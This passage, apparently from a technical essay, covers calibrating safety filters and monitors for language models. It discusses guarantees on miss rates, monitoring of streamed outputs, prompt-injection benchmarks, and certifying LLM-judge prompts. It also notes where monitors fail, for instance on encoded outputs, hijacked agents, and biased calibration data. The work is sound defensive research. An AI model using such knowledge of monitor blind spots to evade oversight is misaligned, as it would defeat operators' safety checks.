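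Cruder bounds require far more examples. Luo and colleagues say that a high-probability guarantee needs on the order of 1/α² examples, while an average guarantee needs on the order of 1/α. Their figure for the high-probability guarantee comes from the simple Hoeffding inequality. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, that inequality requires almost 15,000 examples even if the filter misses none of them, about 150 times as many as the average guarantee needs. With the exact bound, the high-probability guarantee needs about three times as many examples as the average one.

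The MS-COCO experiment shows the same waste. Risk-controlling prediction sets with a Hoeffding bound never exceeded the limit, although they were allowed to in 5% of splits, and their lists averaged 3.57 labels, compared with 2.93 for conformal risk control. Snell and Griffiths' method exceeded the limit in 5.11% of splits, and its lists averaged 3.04 labels. It computes a probability distribution for the loss from the calibration examples. For yes-or-no misses, this is the Beta distribution from the proof of the rank rule, so their method and the rank rule choose the same threshold.

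The choice of bound matters more when the loss is graded. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tried to certify language models on tasks such as extracting names from text, limiting the error among the answers a system releases. At strict limits, Kotte certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and score with the Hoeffding bound, 72 with a bound that accounts for how much the errors vary, and 80 with a bound based on a sequence of bets.

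Bates and colleagues also suggest calibrating on around 1,000 examples for a 10% limit and a few thousand for a 1% limit, to bring the upper bound within 10% of the true risk. These sizes are too small for yes-or-no misses, which vary more than graded losses with the same average. At a true miss rate of 1%, getting that close takes more than 15,000 examples, even with δ = 10%.

### Which guarantee suits a safety case

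A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Luo and colleagues compare how a driver and a company with a large fleet would read one. A driver will rarely face more than one imminent collision, so the driver cares about the probability that the warning fails on that occasion. The company faces many imminent collisions and has to worry that the failures will cluster.

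Like the fleet operator, an AI company that runs one filter over all its traffic calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every output. If an unlucky calibration sample sets the threshold too loosely, the filter exceeds the maximum miss rate until the company recalibrates. The high-probability guarantee is the right one for such a filter, especially when a single miss could do grave harm.

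The average guarantee makes more sense for an operator with many separately calibrated filters, say one per customer. Suppose 100 filters each have their own 99 calibration examples and receive equal numbers of harmful outputs. Their combined miss rate will be close to 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Around 37 of the filters will exceed 1%, so the operator can claim a miss rate of about 1% overall but can't promise each customer a maximum of 1%.

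An average guarantee does not cap the long-run frequency of undesirable events. Once the operator has fixed the threshold, that frequency settles at the threshold's true rate, which may well be above the user's limit. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a helpful model may act alone and when a more cautious one should choose. It overstates this guarantee in saying that the long-run frequency will not exceed the limit.

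The same filter can have both kinds of guarantee, with different numbers. With the threshold at the lowest of 99 calibration scores, the miss rate is at most 1% on average, and at most 3.0% with 95% confidence. A safety case can give both, but should base its conclusion on the second. It should also give the number of calibration examples and misses. A reader who knows that the filter missed none of 99 examples can calculate that the miss rate exceeds 5% in 0.6% of calibration draws, whereas the average guarantee alone shows only that this happens in at most 20% of draws.

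### Scoring an output while the model writes it

So far the filter has scored each output once, when it was complete. Many systems show text to the user as the model writes it, or let a model take one action after another, so a filter has to check the unfinished output repeatedly. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ be the scores after each step, where a step may be a word, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The filter sounds the alarm at the first score at or above the threshold t. It therefore misses a harmful sequence only if every score stays below t, that is, if

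$$\max(s_1,\dots,s_T) < t.$$

For calibration, each sequence's score is the highest score it receives. The operator collects these maxima from the held-out harmful sequences and applies either the average rule or the rank rule to them. The sample size is the number of sequences, so a thousand steps from 20 conversations count as 20 examples.

Setting the threshold from individual step scores instead can make it far too low. Suppose each output has ten steps with independent scores. In a harmful output, one step's score comes from a bell curve centred on 4, and the other nine come from a bell curve centred on 0, as in harmless steps. If an operator pools all the steps from harmful outputs and sets the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it, the threshold is −1.6 and the filter blocks almost every output. The correct threshold for a 5% miss rate, based on the highest step score in each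 harmful output, is 2.39.

Even at that threshold, the filter flags 8% of harmless outputs, while a filter that scores each output once would flag 0.9%. Each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40.1% over ten independent checks and 64.2% over twenty. If the checks are not independent, the rate over ten can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so data on single checks cannot determine it.

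Gao uses the same rank rule with the classes exchanged, which limits false alarms instead of misses. The paper also shows how hard it can be to get enough calibration data when each whole task counts as one example. In one test of web-browsing agents, only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for calibration. The method set no threshold because certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes 29.

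Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages and other tool results contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case. One monitor scored a hijacked attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. With two other monitors, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao attributes the excess to a mismatch between calibration and test cases.

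### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether a single threshold can compete with more elaborate monitors. They calibrated one threshold for all steps, once with conformal risk control and once with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. (Their scores measure safety, so their alarm sounds when a score falls too low.)

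The competing method was e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues proposed in 2025. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be for a bad sequence than for a good one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. If the ratio is exact, the probability that a good sequence ever reaches that level is at most α, however long the sequence runs, but in practice a classifier has to estimate the ratio at each step. A second version of e-valuator sets the alarm level from the highest ratios in held-out good sequences, so it again calibrates a threshold on maxima, but for a learned score.

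Two of the datasets concern harmful text. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave and rated how successful they were. Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard to score each conversation after every turn. FineHarm contains single exchanges, which they scored word by word with a small model fine-tuned for this task on FineHarm's training data.

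All the monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both datasets. The share of harmful sequences they caught depended mostly on the scoring model. On FineHarm the monitors caught nearly all harmful sequences, and the simple thresholds did best. On Red Teaming they caught less than 80%, and the second version of e-valuator did best. An operator who wanted a 1% miss rate from Llama Guard on such conversations would have to accept many more false alarms, whichever method set the threshold.

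The simple thresholds also raised the alarm earlier on both datasets. They were also earlier in a third experiment, in which the monitors looked for wrong solutions to maths problems. They flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, but e-valuator eventually caught more of them. The first version of e-valuator exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models that wrote the solutions.

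For a safety filter, the opposite calibration, which limits misses, matters more. Schirmer and colleagues tried this only on the maths problems. Both rules kept the miss rate within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models that guarantees a limit on misses, and e-valuator cannot provide this guarantee. Such limits are still untested on harmful conversations, so it is unclear whether the number of false alarms there would be tolerable.

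Calibrating for misses also takes more data, because only the bad sequences count. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, so collecting 299 wrong solutions would take about 2,990 problems. Mistral-7B solved only 26%, so about 400 would be enough. An operator could save some examples by replacing the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound with the exact binomial bound, which applies because each bad sequence is either caught or missed.

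A limit on missed sequences does not limit delay. An alarm at the last step counts as a success, even though the user has already read almost the whole answer. If labellers mark where the harm begins, the operator can calibrate on the highest score up to that point, so a later alarm counts as a miss. The same proof applies because each sequence still contributes one number, but the threshold will be lower and false alarms more frequent.

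### Rewriting after an alarm

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) describe a system that checks each claim as the model completes it. If the guard model rates a claim as too risky, the system deletes it and has the model write a new one. The authors prove that the basic version produces the same distribution of outputs as writing complete answers until one passes, provided that a single unsafe claim makes the whole output unsafe.

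Retrying after a filter blocks an answer can raise the share of delivered answers that are harmful far above the filter's miss rate. For example, a model might answer a prompt harmfully 90% of the time, and its filter might have a 1% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate. If the system stops after one attempt, the user receives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If it retries until an answer passes, the user receives a harmful answer one time in eleven, because 0.9% of attempts are harmful and pass, while 9% are harmless and pass. An operator who allows retries should therefore calibrate and test the whole procedure, counting each request once, however many attempts it takes.

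Kang and colleagues certify their whole procedure with a Hoeffding-Bentkus-type bound, but they measure risk by the guard model's own score. If the guard scores instructions for making a weapon as safe, those instructions lower the certified risk. Limiting real misses requires labels that do not come from the guard.

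## Choosing a filter and certifying it on the same examples

The rank rule certifies one scoring model, fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. Operators usually compare several guard models, network layers or prompt wordings and keep whichever raises the fewest false alarms. If the calibration set influences that choice, the chosen filter's miss rate can exceed α with probability greater than δ.

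### A test on Llama Guard

In *LLM Representations for Enhanced Asymmetric Error Classification*, Chaudhary, Vega and colleagues applied the umbrella algorithm to two sizes of the guard model Llama Guard 3. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the layer's activations to tell unsafe answers from safe ones, then set its threshold with the rank rule. Their data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled questions and model answers. They used 8,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. They held out half of the unsafe training examples for calibration. The limits were α = 10% and δ = 5%.

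| Guard model | Filter | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | The guard's own verdict | 51% | 3% |
| | Classifier on layer 14 of 16 | 8% | 38% |
| 8 billion parameters | The guard's own verdict | 46% | 4% |
| | Classifier on layer 14 of 32 | 9% | 29% |

With about 2,000 held-out examples, the rank rule should give an average miss rate just under 9%, so both results are close to what the theory predicts.

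The gain probably comes mostly from changing the threshold rather than from using the activations. Suppose the guard's own scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful examples and one for harmless ones. The default error rates would then put the centers of the curves about 1.9 standard deviations apart for both guard sizes. Lowering the threshold until the small guard missed 8% and the large one 9% would give false alarm rates of about 33% and 30%, close to those of the new classifiers. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their classifiers only with the guard's default verdict, so an operator who can read the guard's score should try calibrating that first.

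Their other baseline is less informative. It used ordinary logistic regressions from layers 5 and 4 with default thresholds, which had error rates of about 50% in both directions, no better than chance. The layer-14 classifiers, by contrast, rank answers well enough that a balanced threshold would give errors of roughly 20% in each direction.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran the same procedure on two tasks outside safety, with five language models each. The tasks were to pick out the sentences that help answer a medical question and the database columns needed for a query. The error to limit was discarding a relevant item. On the medical task, the error rate was 11% for four models and 10% for the fifth. On the database task, the rates were 5%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 14%. Six of the ten results were above the 10% limit, far more than a δ of 5% would suggest.

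### How picking the best of several filters inflates δ

One possible cause is that each reported result comes from the best of 16 to 48 layers, depending on the model. Each layer had its own threshold, which had up to a 5% chance of being too high.

To see what this can do, suppose an operator has 20 scoring models that are equally good and calibrates each on 1,000 harmful examples with α = δ = 5%. Each filter then has a 4.3% chance of exceeding the limit. The models rank outputs equally well, so the filter with the fewest false alarms is simply the one whose threshold came out highest, and it also misses the most. It is within the limit only if all 20 are. If the calibration errors are independent, the chance that it exceeds 5% is

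$$1-(1-0.043)^{20} = 58\%.$$

Filters calibrated on the same examples tend to err together, which reduces the effect. The table shows both cases and the downside of the repair described below.

| Filters compared | Chance that the chosen one exceeds 5%, independent errors | Same, errors with correlation 0.9 | Rank after Bonferroni correction | False alarm rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
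| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 39 | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 35 | 43% |
| 20 | 58% | 12% | 32 | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 23% | 25 | 48% |

(The false alarm rates are for the bell curves with means 2 apart, at the average miss rate.)

Layers of one network are probably closer to the correlated case. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) measured how well each layer of several language models reveals a property of the model's output, and found that the best three layers gave almost identical results. Two layers with similar results could still miss different examples, but neighbouring layers compute much the same thing.

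The problem remains even if the operator measures false alarms on fresh data. A layer whose threshold came out too high by luck will have fewer false alarms on any dataset, so it is still more likely to be chosen. The operator has to choose the layer before setting its threshold, for instance by how well each layer ranks the examples in a separate validation set. The operator then applies the rank rule once, to the chosen layer, at the full δ.

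### Why the other tasks exceeded 10%

The paper by Chaudhary and colleagues describes the choice of layer in two ways. The caption of its results table says that they reported the classifier with the lowest unprotected error among those whose protected error was within α, but doesn't say which data they used to choose it. The text says that they chose the layer on a validation set containing a tenth of the training data. The text is probably right, because if they had used the test data, they would have reported a protected error of 11% or 14% only if every layer had exceeded α.

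Studies that measured the bias from choosing on test data found very different amounts. *GateWatch* (2026), which tests small logic circuits as monitors of language models, reports that choosing each method's settings on the test data raised its average accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data raised the best layer's result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

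Selection looks like a minor cause in Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments. On the safety task, picking the best of 32 equally good layers with a correlation of 0.9 would raise the average miss rate by about 0.4 percentage points. On the database task, which had only about 200 held-out relevant columns, selection would add about one percentage point to an expected error of just under 7%.

Small test sets explain more. The database test contained about 113 relevant columns, so an error of 14% means the classifier discarded about 16. If the columns were independent, a correctly calibrated classifier would do that badly about 2% of the time. With five models, one such result is unlucky but not extraordinary. The medical test had about 700 relevant sentences, and an error of 11% is between one and two standard deviations above the expected rate of just under 9%. All five models were tested on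 the same sentences, so the four results of 11% are much weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

However, the columns and sentences were not independent. The 113 columns came from 20 queries, so discarding every relevant column of one query would add about five points to the error. The calibration examples may also have been too easy. Chaudhary and colleagues held out half of the relevant examples for calibration, apparently without keeping whole queries together, while the test used new queries. The classifier would then have trained on other columns for the same queries used in calibration, and the resulting threshold would discard too many relevant examples when the queries were new.

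The pattern across tasks fits this last explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues chose among layers in all three tasks, but the average error was above its expected value only in the two built from queries, by two to three points. On BeaverTails, the third task, it was slightly below. Two guard models and ten other results are too few to settle the question, but rerunning the experiment with whole queries held out would be a simple way to test the explanation.

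### Bonferroni and Learn-then-Test

An operator who wants to choose among K filters after calibrating them can allow for the choice in advance with the Bonferroni correction, which runs the rank rule for each filter at δ/K instead of δ. The chance that at least one filter's miss rate exceeds α is then at most K × δ/K = δ. All K filters are therefore within the limit at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can keep any of them, for any reason. This holds however closely related the filters are, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

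The correction raises the false alarm rate only slightly, as the table above shows. With 20 candidates, the rank falls from 39 to 32 and the false alarm rate rises from 41% to 44%. With 1,000 candidates, the false alarm rate rises to 48%. The binomial probability shrinks quickly as the permitted number of misses falls, so a much smaller δ requires only a slightly lower rank. The minimum sample size follows the same formula with δ/K in place of δ, so it grows only with the logarithm of K. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, the minimum is 299 harmful examples for one candidate, 597 for 20 and 986 for 1,000.

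*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this idea to any list of settings, such as prompts or pairs of thresholds for a chain of two filters. For each setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that its true miss rate is above α. The p-value is the probability that a filter with a miss rate of exactly α would miss no more of the calibration examples than this one did. This is the same binomial probability used in the rank rule.

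The method certifies a setting when its p-value is small enough, using any rule that keeps the chance of one or more false certifications at or below δ. The simplest such rule is Bonferroni, which requires p ≤ δ/K when K settings are tested. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the operator can then use the same data to choose the certified setting with the lowest false alarm rate without invalidating the guarantee.

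Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The rank rule is an example, since it amounts to starting from the strictest threshold and loosening it until a test fails.

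Testing thresholds in sequence can stop too early if the order is poor. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which concerns medical questions answered by language models, limits the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. That share can fall as the system answers more questions. A single wrong answer among the few most confident ones would end the sequence at once, even if looser settings were safe. The paper therefore tests a whole grid of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, and none of its 50 random splits exceeded the target. A single filter does not have this problem, because its miss rate can only rise as its threshold rises.

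Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each certified setting passes its share of δ to its neighbours. This suits settings with no single natural order, such as pairs of thresholds, because the operator can concentrate δ on the most promising pairs and search outward from them.

Several recent systems for language models use the plain Bonferroni correction. Kang and colleagues apply it to the settings of their claim-by-claim guard, though their proof assumes the tests are independent, which Bonferroni does not require. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method whose guarantee holds on average and compares it with Learn-then-Test on 20 candidate thresholds. It concludes that Learn-then-Test may be preferable for a fixed deployment.

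### Certifying a prompt when the filter gives no score

Many operators build a filter by telling a general-purpose language model to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Such a "judge" often provides no score. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's interface for Claude does not return word probabilities, and neither do OpenAI's reasoning models. With no threshold to adjust, the operator can only change the judge's instructions, and must find a prompt that meets the limit on misses while blocking little harmless text.

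Their simpler method, CPS (certified prompt search), applies Learn-then-Test to prompts. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts, each from a different random sample of the training data. CPS then runs all 20 on a certification set that the optimiser never saw. It certifies each prompt whose Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate, computed at δ/20, is at most α. It returns the certified prompt that passes the most harmless examples, or nothing if it certifies none.

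Jawad and colleagues tried this on four datasets, with δ = 10%. The two input datasets are BIPIA, which contains instructions hidden in documents that a model reads, and Deepset, which contains direct attempts to override a model's instructions. The other two cover outputs that leak a confidential system prompt or private information.

| Dataset | Malicious examples for training | For certification | For testing |
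|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 301 | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | 58 | 149 | 55 |
| System-prompt leaks | 53 | 140 | 52 |
| Private information | 299 | 889 | 306 |

The experiments on the two input datasets used two OpenAI models as judges and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, which makes twelve settings. CPS failed to certify any prompt in four of them.

Those failures have two different causes. With 149 attacks and 20 candidate prompts, a prompt can miss at most 5 attacks (3.4%) if it is to be certified at a 10% maximum miss rate. The limit is this strict mainly because the sample is small, and CPS failed on this sample with both judges. Fixed-sequence testing would have helped, because if the operator ordered the 20 prompts by how few training attacks each missed, the first could miss 9 of the 149 and still pass.

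The BIPIA sample was large enough, but CPS still failed with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge at miss-rate limits of both 10% and 20%, because the optimiser had not written a strict enough prompt. At the 20% limit, a prompt could miss about 16.5% of the 903 attacks and still pass.

### Searching with feedback from the calibration set

Jawad and colleagues' second method, CRISP, writes new prompts based on earlier test results. It starts from one prompt and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt so that it lets through harmless examples it had blocked, and rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt so that it catches attacks it had missed. The rewriting model receives only training examples, but the certification set determines which prompts count as certified, and therefore which ones are rewritten and how.

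This breaks the Bonferroni argument, which needs a list of candidates fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which measured over 63% accuracy when tested on the held-out set again.

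They addressed this by releasing very little information about the held-out set. If a result on the training data agrees with the held-out data, the analyst learns only that it agrees. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out figure with random noise added, which uses up one of a limited number of such corrections.

CRISP uses a later version of this idea called Guess-and-Check, from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. For each new prompt it works as follows:

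1. **Guess.** Compute an upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If the bound is above α, reject the prompt without touching the certification set.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, compute the same kind of bound from the certification set. If the training bound is the higher of the two, release the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. **Correct.** If the check fails, release the certification set's miss rate, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin that covers the rounding. Record a failure. When the remaining confidence no longer allows a valid correction, stop the search.

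The proof covers every prompt the search could produce. Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, the next prompt depends only on the results released so far. In principle, one could therefore write out a tree of every possible sequence of results, with the prompt that would follow each, before opening the certification set. Because these prompts are fixed in advance, an ordinary confidence bound is valid for each of them. The last step is to divide δ among the branches so that the shares total at most δ, as in a Bonferroni correction over the whole tree.

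Because a successful check has only one possible result, it adds no branches. Releasing exact miss counts from 903 attacks would instead create up to 904 branches at every check, and δ would be spread too thinly after a few. With no failed checks, the i-th check gets an error probability of

$$\delta\left(\frac{6}{\pi^2}\right)^2\frac{1}{i^2}\approx\frac{0.37\,\delta}{i^2}.$$

These terms add up to less than δ however many checks there are, so nobody has to decide in advance when to stop.

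### Results of CRISP

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings. The table gives the share of test attacks the chosen prompt missed, followed by the share of harmless test examples it passed.

| Judge and dataset | α | CPS: missed / harmless passed | CRISP: missed / harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
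| GPT-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 2% / 83% |
| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | none certified | 1% / 78% |
| | 20% | none certified | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. The starting prompt missed 29% to 60% of attacks. On the two output datasets, which Jawad and colleagues tested only at α = 30%, the certified prompts missed 8% to 22%. For system-prompt leaks, CRISP's prompt passed only 60% of harmless answers, while CPS's passed 78%.

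When CPS did find a prompt at 10%, it passed 84% of harmless examples, compared with 58% for CRISP's. This is partly because Guess-and-Check requires CRISP's prompts to satisfy the bound on the small training set first. On BIPIA at α = 10%, a new prompt may miss at most 20 of the 301 training attacks (6.6%) at the first check, and at most 12 (4.0%) at the twentieth. CPS doesn't require a prompt to satisfy a bound on the training set, and it accepts up to 67 misses among the 903 certification attacks (7.4%).

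The problem is more severe on Deepset, which has 58 training attacks. At α = 10%, the error probability available at the fifth check is so small that the training bound exceeds 10% even for a prompt that catches every training attack. CRISP can therefore check at most four prompts against the certification set and automatically rejects every later rewrite.

It is also unclear how much the feedback from the certification set helped, because CPS and CRISP also differ in how they produce prompts: CPS uses a general optimiser that aims at average performance, while CRISP asks for rewrites aimed at specific misses and false alarms. An operator could run CRISP's rewriting with feedback from the training data alone, producing up to 41 prompts, and then certify all of them with a Bonferroni correction. On BIPIA, with a 10% maximum miss rate, each prompt could miss up to 65 of the 903 attacks and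 still pass, almost as many as with 20 candidates. Jawad and colleagues did not test this combination, though it would have taken little extra work. Experiments by Rogers and colleagues give another reason to try it, since Guess-and-Check answered more questions than using fresh data for each one only when the dataset had at least about 2,000 examples.

Long searches improved the results little. In a separate run on BIPIA with GPT-5.4-mini and α = 20%, the first rewrite was already certifiable, but it passed only half of the harmless test examples. By round 10, the best certified prompt passed 83% of them and missed 11% of attacks. The search found no better certified prompt in the next 30 rounds.

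To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated the whole CRISP procedure on 50 random splits of BIPIA, each with 600 malicious and 600 harmless examples. Each run used ten rounds of search. At α = 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts were within the limit on the test data. At α = 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 prompts were within the limit. Setting δ = 10% allowed up to about five failures.

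This record shows that CRISP is cautious. The average miss rate on the test data was 9% for the 20% limit and 15% for the 30% limit, so few splits came close to failing. The certificates do not show how far the miss rate falls below the limit, so an operator could not use that margin to block less of the harmless text. The 50 splits overlap because they all draw their malicious examples from the same pool of about 1,500, which makes them weaker evidence than 50 new datasets would be.

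### How far these limits are from 1%

The smallest α that CPS can certify is the upper bound for a prompt that misses nothing. With m malicious examples, 20 candidates and δ = 10%, that is

$$\alpha_{\min} = 1-\left(\frac{0.10}{20}\right)^{1/m}.$$

This gives 3.5% for Deepset's 149 attacks and 3.7% for the 140 system-prompt leaks, the smallest of the four certification sets. CRISP's limits are higher because of its training sets. Even at the first check, the lowest α it can certify is 5.5% for Deepset and 6.0% for system-prompt leaks.

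Certifying a 1% limit with 20 candidates requires 528 malicious examples, and a 0.1% limit requires 5,296. BIPIA has 903, which is enough for the 1% limit, but a prompt could miss only one of them. The strictest prompt in the table missed about 1% of test attacks and blocked 22% of harmless documents, so a prompt that missed only one attack in 900 would presumably block many more. A better judge would help more on BIPIA than a larger sample.

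A filter certified at the limits Jawad and colleagues achieved is useful mainly as one layer among several. The service from the first section produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day, so a 10% limit allows 100 of them through and a 30% limit allows 300, while a 0.1% limit would allow one.

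## Collecting and labelling the harmful examples

The guarantees so far assume that the operator has a calibration set of a few hundred correctly labelled harmful outputs, drawn at random from all the harmful outputs the system produces. Harmful outputs are so rare that building such a set requires labelling a huge number of outputs. Other ways of collecting examples require less labelling, but they change what the guarantee covers.

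### The labour of random sampling

On the service from the first section, 1 output in 10,000 is harmful. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmful examples, so an operator who labels random outputs has to label about 3 million. At 30 seconds each, that is 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of work for one person.

A language model can do most of the reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Using a language model instead of human reviewers cut the cost more than tenfold. But when violations are rare, even a labeller with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks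 a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of what it flags will be acceptable. On our service, where harm is ten times rarer, the same labeller would flag about 3,000 harmless outputs along with the 299 harmful ones.

People can check 3,300 outputs, so a two-stage search is feasible. Its weakness is that nobody checks the harmful outputs the language model misses.

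### Labelling only what the filter flags

Labelling only the outputs that an existing filter has blocked would yield many harmful examples but none of the filter's misses, which are all among the outputs it passed. Statisticians call it verification bias when the result of the test under study affects whether an example gets a true label.

With the bell curves whose means are 2 apart, an existing filter with a threshold of 1 misses 16% of harmful outputs. The operator labels blocked outputs until 1,000 harmful ones have been found, then applies the rank rule with α = δ = 5%. Every calibration score is at least 1, so the new threshold is above 1. The new filter therefore misses the same 16% plus, on average, 3.9% of the rest, for a total of 19%. The calculated limit is 5%, and labelling more blocked outputs would not reveal the error.

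User reports have a similar gap. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for, and those users would include anyone who deliberately sought a dangerous answer and got it.

### Sampling the outputs that passed

The standard repair is to label some of the passed outputs too, chosen at random with known probabilities. At Pinterest, the probability of sampling an item is proportional to

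$$C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score, and ν and γ control how much each matters. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to its probability, so an output with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 outputs. This removes the bias however bad the risk score is.

The drawback is that the estimated miss rate has high variance. The filter in the first section blocks 990 harmful outputs a day and passes 10 among nearly 10 million harmless ones, so its true miss rate is 1%. Suppose the operator labels everything the filter blocks and 1 in 100 of the outputs it passes, or about 110,000 outputs a day. On 90% of days, the sample contains none of the 10 misses, and the estimated miss rate is zero. On most of the other days, it contains one, which counts as 100, and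 the estimate is 9%.

Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 990 harmful examples have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 39, although there are 1,000 examples.

Sampling uniformly at random from the outputs the filter passed doesn't save any labour either. To show with 95% confidence that 10 million passed outputs include at most 10 harmful ones, the operator has to label about 3 million and find none.

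If most misses score just below the threshold, an operator can find them much faster by concentrating on outputs in that range. On the bell curves with means 4 apart and a 1% miss rate, 87% of the missed outputs score between 1 and the threshold of 1.67, but only 12% of the harmless outputs that pass do. This approach relies on the scoring model ranking most misses above most of the harmless outputs that pass. Harmful outputs in a code that the model can't decode could score anywhere.

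Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove a guarantee for this kind of sampling, and they name safety classifiers for language models as one use. For each candidate threshold, their method places a series of imaginary bets that the threshold is safe, starting with a stake of 1. Each output multiplies the stake by

$$1+\lambda\left(\theta-\frac{L}{q}R\right).$$

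Here θ is the limit on the risk, λ is the size of the bet, and q is the probability of labelling this output. L is 1 if the operator labels the output, and R is 1 if the output is harmful and passes the filter. Both are 0 otherwise. If the threshold is unsafe, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore check the stake after every output and accept the threshold as soon as the stake reaches 1/δ.

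However, the guarantee limits the share of all outputs that are harmful and pass the filter, not the miss rate. On our service, a 1% miss rate corresponds to θ = 1 in a million, but the operator can make this conversion only if they know how common harm is. The method also has to keep λ small enough that one heavily weighted miss cannot make the stake negative, so its basic version needs at least 3 million labels at this θ, even if it never finds a miss.

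### Red-team and synthetic examples

Few operators will label 3 million outputs for one threshold. Most will pay testers to provoke harmful outputs or have a language model write them. Either method can produce thousands of examples in days. The rank rule still works on these examples, but the limit on the miss rate then applies only to harmful outputs produced in the same way.

Suppose the synthetic examples are slightly more blatant than real ones, so their scores centre on 2.5 instead of 2. With 1,000 of them and α = δ = 5%, the threshold is about 0.74 on average, and the filter misses about 10% of real harmful outputs. If skilled red-team testers write attacks that are harder to detect than ordinary misuse, the threshold will instead be too low and the filter will raise extra false alarms.

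The mix of harmful examples matters as much as their difficulty. Filters miss some forms of attack far more often than others, so the measured miss rate depends largely on how many examples of each form the writers choose to include.

The operator can set a threshold with synthetic examples and then test it on a small number of real ones. If the filter misses at most one of 93 randomly sampled real harmful outputs, the Clopper-Pearson bound limits its miss rate on real traffic to 5%, whatever the synthetic examples were like.

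### Near-duplicates

Generated sets often start from a small number of "seeds", such as 100 harmful requests that a language model rewrites 30 times each. Near-copies like these contain less information than 3,000 independent examples. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

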